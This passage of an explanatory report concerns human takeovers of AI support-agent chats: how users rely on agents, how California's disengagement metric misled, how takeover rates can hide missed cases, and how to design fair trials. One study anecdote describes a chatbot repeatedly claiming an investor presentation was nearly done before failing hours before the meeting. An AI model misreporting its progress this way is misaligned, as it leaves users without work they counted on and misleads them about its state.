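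In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants overrode AI advice more often and got more answers right when they could gain or lose money. But they were still less willing to say "I don't know" than people who had no AI to consult. A user who never thinks "I don't know" has no reason to ask for a person, so a safeguard that depends on users asking won't help them.

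### When usefulness matters more than trust

Users may keep relying on an agent they don't trust. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day. They collected diaries, interviewed participants and watched them at home or at work. Participants said that using AI had increased their agency, meaning their ability to shape their own lives. These gains often mattered more to them than the AI's errors, including serious ones.

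One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare an investor presentation. It repeatedly said the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her with much larger things, including leaving a religious cult. A medical student who had received an invented figure in investment advice told the researchers, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

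If this is common, a takeover that damages trust may hardly affect how much people use an agent, and the exposed-error effect will be smaller in practice than in questionnaires. The study can't show how common it is. All the participants were daily users, so people who had given up after a bad mistake weren't interviewed. Several of the researchers work for Google, which sells such systems. People who use a general assistant for their careers and relationships also have more reason to forgive it than customers who want a refund from a shop's chatbot.

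The argument also suggests that takeovers have a drawback that questions about trust would not reveal. A customer who was arranging a payment themselves may feel that Priya has taken the decision away from them, even if they trust her and the bank completely. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people accept a model more readily when they can adjust its forecasts, which suggests that Priya could instead hold the payment, explain what worries her and let the customer decide after checking who the man is. This may take longer than cancelling the payment, but the customer keeps some control and learns how to judge the next call.

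Beacock and colleagues found that people with unstable lives, such as those short of money or support, used AI for more sensitive matters and reported the largest gains. These users may be the least likely to leave after a failure. If they return after a takeover, that doesn't necessarily mean it reassured them, since they may have nobody else to ask.

### Learning to ask for a person

A takeover can send users to staff sooner even if it doesn't change their opinion of the agent. Suppose trying the agent takes t minutes and solves the problem with probability q, while reaching a person and finishing with them takes s minutes. Trying the agent first takes t + (1 − q)s minutes on average, and asking for a person at once takes s, so trying the agent first is faster if q is greater than t/s.

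A customer might expect the agent to take 4 minutes and succeed 70 percent of the time, and a person to take 16 minutes, mostly in a queue. Trying the agent first saves time on average if its success rate is above a threshold of 4/16, or 25 percent, so the customer starts with the agent. Then a supervisor takes over one of their chats without being asked and settles the matter in 5 minutes. If the customer expects the same next time, the threshold rises to 4/5, or 80 percent. They will now ask for a person at once, although they still think the agent succeeds 70 percent of the time. A fast takeover may therefore create more demand for staff than a slow one.

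The customer probably now underestimates the usual wait for a person, because an alarm brought the supervisor to them ahead of everyone who had asked for one and was waiting. An operator can correct this by showing the current wait when someone asks for a person.

There is little evidence on how strong this effect is. Lisa's customers asked for an employee more often if a notice at the start mentioned one, but the experiment didn't follow them into later chats. When Braggaar and colleagues' participants ranked the three responses, 42 percent put the list of options first and 41 percent put the member of staff first. Those who disliked being passed to staff mostly mentioned the delay, and people preferred staff for complex questions. That suggests users will ask for a person sooner only in some kinds of conversation. An operator should want this if the agent handles those conversations badly.

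### When following fewer answers is an improvement

Suppose a user follows 90 of an agent's 100 answers before a takeover and 70 of the next 100 afterwards. In each hundred, 80 answers are right and 20 are wrong. Before the takeover, the user follows right and wrong answers at the same rate, so they follow 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. The table shows three ways they could follow 20 fewer answers afterwards. A decision counts as right if the user follows a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

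| | Right answers followed, of 80 | Wrong answers followed, of 20 | Answers followed | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the takeover | 72 | 18 | 90 | 74 |
| Drops mostly wrong answers | 70 | 0 | 70 | 90 |
| Drops answers at random | 56 | 14 | 70 | 62 |
| Drops only right answers | 52 | 18 | 70 | 54 |

The number of answers the user relies on falls from 90 to 70 in each case, but the number of right decisions rises by 16 in one and falls by 20 in another. The change is an improvement if more than half of the 20 dropped answers were wrong. General suspicion doesn't meet that condition, because a user who drops answers at random gives up 16 right ones to avoid 4 wrong ones.

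This count gives every mistake equal weight. If following a wrong answer is k times as bad as rejecting a right one, dropping answers at random is worthwhile when 4k is greater than 16, which means k is above 4. A k above 4 is plausible for payments to strangers, where a needless refusal means a delay and a wrong approval can cost £2,400, but it is unlikely for questions about opening hours.

What the supervisor tells the user could determine which of these cases follows. "Sorry, the assistant got that wrong" gives the user a reason to doubt everything the assistant writes, while "The assistant can't tell who is on the phone with you, so call us before you pay anyone who is hurrying you" explains which answers to doubt. Participants in Følstad and colleagues' study rated the same chatbot about 1 out of 7 for one task and nearly 6 for another, so people can judge a chatbot separately for different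 tasks. Nobody has tested whether a supervisor's explanation helps them do this.

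## Counting takeovers and testing whether they help

The bank can easily count how often Priya and her colleagues take over, and a falling count looks like progress. California used a similar measure for self-driving cars for over a decade, then dropped it in 2026. The evidence of the measure's problems comes from driving, but most of them would also arise in a chat.

### California's disengagement reports

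From 2014, companies testing self-driving cars on California's public roads had to send the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a yearly report of their disengagements. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement meant switching off the self-driving mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately.

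The last reports cover December 2024 to November 2025. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports more than 9 million test miles for that period, about twice the 4.5 million that CollisionWeek's *California Reported Total Autonomous Test Vehicle Mileage Down by Half* (2025) gives for the year before. *Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles Without Human Intervention*, an analysis by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, gives the figures for three companies.

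| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Zoox's cars seem to be three times as reliable as Waymo's. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the margins of error don't overlap (about 39,000 to 99,000 miles for Zoox and 17,000 to 22,000 for Waymo). But the companies may have counted different things and driven on different roads, and the DMV describes the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

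### Why miles per disengagement misleads

Each company decides for itself what counts as a disengagement, according to The Robot Report. Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country* says Cruise's 2017 report listed only disengagements from what the company called "planned tests". Nissan's left out those that began or ended a drive, while Nvidia's included them.

Companies also chose which roads to test on, and the measure counts a mile of quiet freeway the same as a mile in central San Francisco. It also excludes testing in other states. In Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith calls comparisons between companies "worse than meaningless". Smith says that if he wanted to look good, he would drive easy freeway miles in California and do his real testing elsewhere.

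A company can also raise its miles per disengagement by intervening less. Cruise co-founder Kyle Vogt explains in Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* that test drivers sometimes took over out of courtesy to other drivers, or out of caution when the car could have handled the situation. Suppose a car gets into 100 awkward situations in 100,000 miles, and two of them would end in a crash unless the driver took over. A driver who takes over every time records 1,000 miles per disengagement and no crashes. A driver told to wait might take over 20 times and miss one of the two that lead to a crash, recording 5,000 miles per disengagement and one crash.

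For this reason, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) recommends reading miles per disengagement together with miles per collision. For example, according to an article on Consumer Watchdog's site, Cruise's disengagement rate improved sharply in 2017, but in September and October it reported more crashes than disengagements. Its cars drove 26 percent of the state's test miles that year but were in 21 of the 27 crashes. Cruise said this was partly because it tested almost entirely in San Francisco, so the two figures together still don't establish how safe its cars were.

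The reports also left out commercial services, so they didn't count any of the more than a million trips a month that Waymo's customers were taking in California by September 2025. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), the best company in 2019 had 76 disengagements per million miles, or one every 13,200 miles. Zoox's 2025 figure is more than four times as good, but Waymo's is only 46 percent better, even though Waymo was running a large commercial service by then. One possible reason is that companies keep using their test cars to try new software and harder routes.

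The reports did have the advantage of being the only standardised measure open to the American public, according to Claims Journal (2020). They might also have helped track a single company over time, if it had kept the same cars, roads and rules for intervening. Nuro's miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Its software may have got worse, or Nuro may have given it harder work.

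### What California counts now

The DMV first planned to ask for more. The draft in California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) would have made the reports monthly and included disengagements that a later simulation showed to be unnecessary. Companies objected that disengagements no longer said much about safety. In December 2025 the DMV agreed to drop the reports altogether, as California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* explains. Under the final rules, in force since 28 April 2026, companies report:

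- system failures that made a test driver take over
- immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it
- hard braking during tests on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour
- crashes, and the total miles driven

California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) set 26 August 2026 as the start of monthly reporting. Commercial services must also report immobilisations, every quarter.

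These events are easier to define than a disengagement, but the new rules also have gaps. A company may not have to report a takeover if the test driver stepped in because the car was about to make a mistake and nothing had malfunctioned. A stop also doesn't count as an immobilisation if a remote assistant helps the car get moving again. A chat operator could create the same gap by counting only full takeovers. Its takeover rate would fall if supervisors sent more whispers instead, even if people stepped in as often as before.

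The state can also act on particular failures. In November 2026, the DMV banned Waymo from state freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The cars had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. An average of 19,234 miles between disengagements did not show this problem, which arose on the roads that Smith had called easy.

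### The same flaws in a chat

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that people collect data to monitor many deployed AI systems, then misuse it to rank systems that do different work under different conditions. A takeover rate is easy to misuse in the same way. In this invented example, three operators each handle 10,000 conversations and take over 200 of them.

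| | Good agent | Insensitive alarm | Users who gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Conversations that needed a person | 150 | 600 | 600 |
| A person took over | 140 | 140 | 190 |
| The user left before anyone came | 5 | 20 | 380 |
| Nobody noticed the problem | 5 | 440 | 30 |

The takeover rate can't distinguish an operator that reaches 93 percent of the people who need help from one that reaches 23 percent.

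Users who give up are easy to miss because, as *The Co-Production of Service* (2020) notes, they can leave a chat queue silently. Counting completed transfers also understates demand for a person, because operators sometimes refuse requests when no staff are free, according to *Detecting Egregious Conversations between Customers and Virtual Agents* (2017). *Hanging in the Balance* (2025), a study of Crisis Text Line, counts every conversation the texter abandons as unsuccessful.

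That may be too harsh for a shop or a bank, where some people leave because they have their answer. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) handles silence better. In 49 of its 67 conversations, the user wrote nothing relevant after receiving the advice, and the researchers recorded the outcome as unknown instead of as a lost sale. An operator can also treat silence as unknown by reporting a range. If 60 of 100 users confirm that the agent solved their problem, 10 say it didn't and 30 don't reply, the agent solved the problem for between 60 and 90 percent of users.

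The result also depends on what the operator counts. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* describes a live test in which Airbnb randomly assigned 2,674 users to its old or new support assistant.

| | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that sent the user to a person on request | 5.60% | 3.08% |
| Replies that offered a person | 9.56% | 2.49% |
| Handovers to a person | 8.56% | 8.20% |

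An operator that published only the top row could claim to have cut escalations by 45 percent, although almost as many users as before still ended up with a person. The top two rows are shares of all replies, so they can fall just because conversations get longer. For example, eight handovers in 100 conversations make up 4 percent of replies if each conversation has two replies, and 2 percent if each has four.

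Airbnb's researchers take the steady handover rate as evidence that the new assistant isn't keeping people from help they need. This evidence is weak because the same number of handovers could be going to different users. The test was also small, so if the handover rate is a share of users, the true change could be anything from a fall of 2.5 percentage points to a rise of 1.7.

### What a clean record can prove

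Suppose the bank's agent has handled 10,000 conversations without serious harm. If each conversation independently has the same chance p of ending in serious harm, the chance of none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5 percent. For small p, this is approximately −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n.

By statisticians' rule of three, if 10,000 conversations include no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. A bank with a million conversations a year could therefore have up to 300 serious harms a year. If there were one serious harm in the 10,000, the upper limit would rise to about 4.7 in 10,000.

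The limit is often too optimistic, for several reasons:

- Most conversations carry little risk. If only 200 of the 10,000 involved a payment to a new payee, the limit for those payments is 3/200, or 1.5 percent.
- The bank may not hear about every harm. If it learns of only half, the limit doubles to 6 in 10,000.
- Conversations aren't always independent. When a gang tries the same script on 50 customers, the agent will probably handle all 50 well or all 50 badly, so they provide little more evidence than one.
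- A new model may behave differently, so the count should start again.

Measuring the risk of rare disasters takes far more data. A company would need to drive 300 million miles without a death to show that its self-driving cars cause less than one death per 100 million miles. Lin and colleagues also estimate that demonstrating differences in severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles.

The bank could also use the rule to check how many conversations an alarm might miss. Reviewers could read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations in which no one took over. If none of them needed a person, the alarm could still be missing up to 3 in every 1,000 such conversations, or 300 in every 100,000.

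### A fair test of takeovers

Counting takeovers can't show whether they helped, because people enter conversations that alarms flag or supervisors select, as they did on Taobao. A trial avoids this problem by choosing at random which conversations a person takes over.

The bank should randomise takeovers only for borderline alarms, where it doesn't know whether a takeover would be better for the user. If its threshold for stepping in is a 4 percent risk, it might include conversations with a risk between 3 and 6 percent. Supervisors would take over above that range as usual, and the agent would carry on below it. The result would apply only to borderline cases, but those are the ones the bank needs help deciding.

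A supervisor first reads each borderline conversation and removes any that look dangerous. The software then makes two separate random choices, one about the takeover and one about the notice.

| | Supervisor takes over | Agent carries on |
|---|---|---|
| With a notice | "I'm Dana from the refunds team, and I've taken over from the automated assistant." | "A member of staff has checked this chat. The automated assistant will carry on." |
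| Without a notice | Dana replies without introducing herself | Nothing visible changes |

Both notices are true, because a supervisor has read every chat. Comparing the two groups in which the agent carries on would show whether people check its answers less when they know staff are watching.

Dana's unannounced replies are a hidden takeover, which needs a stronger justification than curiosity. The bank should include only low-stakes problems and people who agreed beforehand to join a study that might not tell them everything. Dana should tell the truth if someone asks who is writing, and the bank should explain the study to everyone when it ends. An operator that doesn't want to hide takeovers could compare a short notice with a fuller one, though that would test the wording and not the effect of secrecy.

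Each user should stay in the same group for the whole trial, since someone who has met Dana once may behave differently next time. Anyone who asks for a person should get one, and supervisors must be free to step in if a conversation turns dangerous. The bank should still count these users in their original group, along with users whom a busy supervisor never reached. If supervisors reach 800 of the 1,000 users assigned to them, dropping the other 200 would remove people who wrote at busy times from one group but not from the other. If the full group of 1,000 does 8 points better than the users left with the agent, the benefit for the 800 is about 8/0.8, or 10 points, assuming the assignment made no difference to the other 200.

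The bank needs about 2,940 users in all to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in resolved problems from 60 to 65 percent. The same users are also enough to detect an effect of that size from a notice. Testing whether the notice changes the effect of a takeover by five points would take about four times as many users.

### What the trial should measure

The bank should use its own records where possible to measure whether a problem was resolved, such as whether the refund arrived, because few users leave a rating. Repeat contact about the same problem within seven days is a useful check on those records. Repeat contact can be low because users gave up, so the bank should also ask a random sample of users who didn't make contact again what happened.

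Correct reliance on later answers, which means following the right ones and catching the wrong ones, is the hardest outcome to measure. The bank can't give customers wrong answers about their own money as a test. It could watch how they respond to the agent's natural mistakes, but it would see only the customers who came back, and the takeover may have affected who did. A better method is to invite everyone in the trial to a paid exercise 30 days later, with invented cases and some wrong answers, and explain the errors afterwards. The bank would also need to check that similar shares of each group accept the invitation.

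On the same date, the bank can count how many customers have gone back to the agent and how many of them asked for a person in their first message. A customer whose problem is solved may have no reason to return, so the number who return means little without the other figures.

### When someone may be in danger

The bank must not randomise whether a person takes over when an alarm signals imminent danger. A trial is fair to its participants only if nobody knows which group will do better and the worst outcome is tolerable. Neither condition is met when a user describes a plan for suicide and a random number could leave them with the AI agent. Someone in that state also can't give meaningful consent to take part.

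Airbnb follows a similar rule in its assistant. Separate detectors send safety-sensitive conversations to people, regardless of the main model's output. Airbnb's researchers test the safety detector offline against human labels, and accept more false alarms to miss fewer cases.

Operators can still compare two forms of prompt human help. For example, they could choose at random whether a counsellor joins the chat or phones the user, if clinicians consider both acceptable and the user has no reason to avoid either. When an operator can't introduce a new service everywhere at once, it can also randomize the order in which regions receive it, then compare regions that have it with those still waiting. Every region would keep its existing crisis support until then.

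Takeovers can also be compared with simulations of what would have happened without them. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports simulations of what cars would have done if trained operators had not switched off the self-driving mode, to see whether the cars would have hit anything. A company running a chat agent could let the agent continue from the point of a past takeover with a simulated user, and ask clinicians to judge its replies. This is less reliable than in driving, because software can predict a car's path much better than a frightened person's next message. The simulation can show that the agent would have given dangerous advice, but not whether the user would have followed it.

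### Figures to report together

| Figure | What it hides on its own |
|---|---|
| Takeovers per 1,000 conversations, by trigger, with whispers and edited replies listed separately | Whether anyone needed them |
| Share of takeovers that reviewers judge necessary | The cases nobody noticed |
| Missed cases in a random sample without takeovers | Rare harms that the sample is too small to catch |
| Requests for a person, the share met and the wait | People who never ask |
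| Users who left before a person arrived | Whether they had solved the problem themselves |
| Problems resolved, and repeat contact within seven days | Whether users now trust wrong answers |
| Right answers followed and wrong answers caught | People who stopped using the agent |
| Serious harms, the number of risky conversations and the upper limit | Harms the operator never heard about |

The operator should publish its definitions with the figures and start a new series whenever it changes the model, the alarm or the kinds of conversation it accepts. Lin and colleagues point out that the company with the most complete data often has an interest in the result. The bank could let an outside auditor draw the random sample of conversations, so that its staff can't choose which failures the auditor sees.
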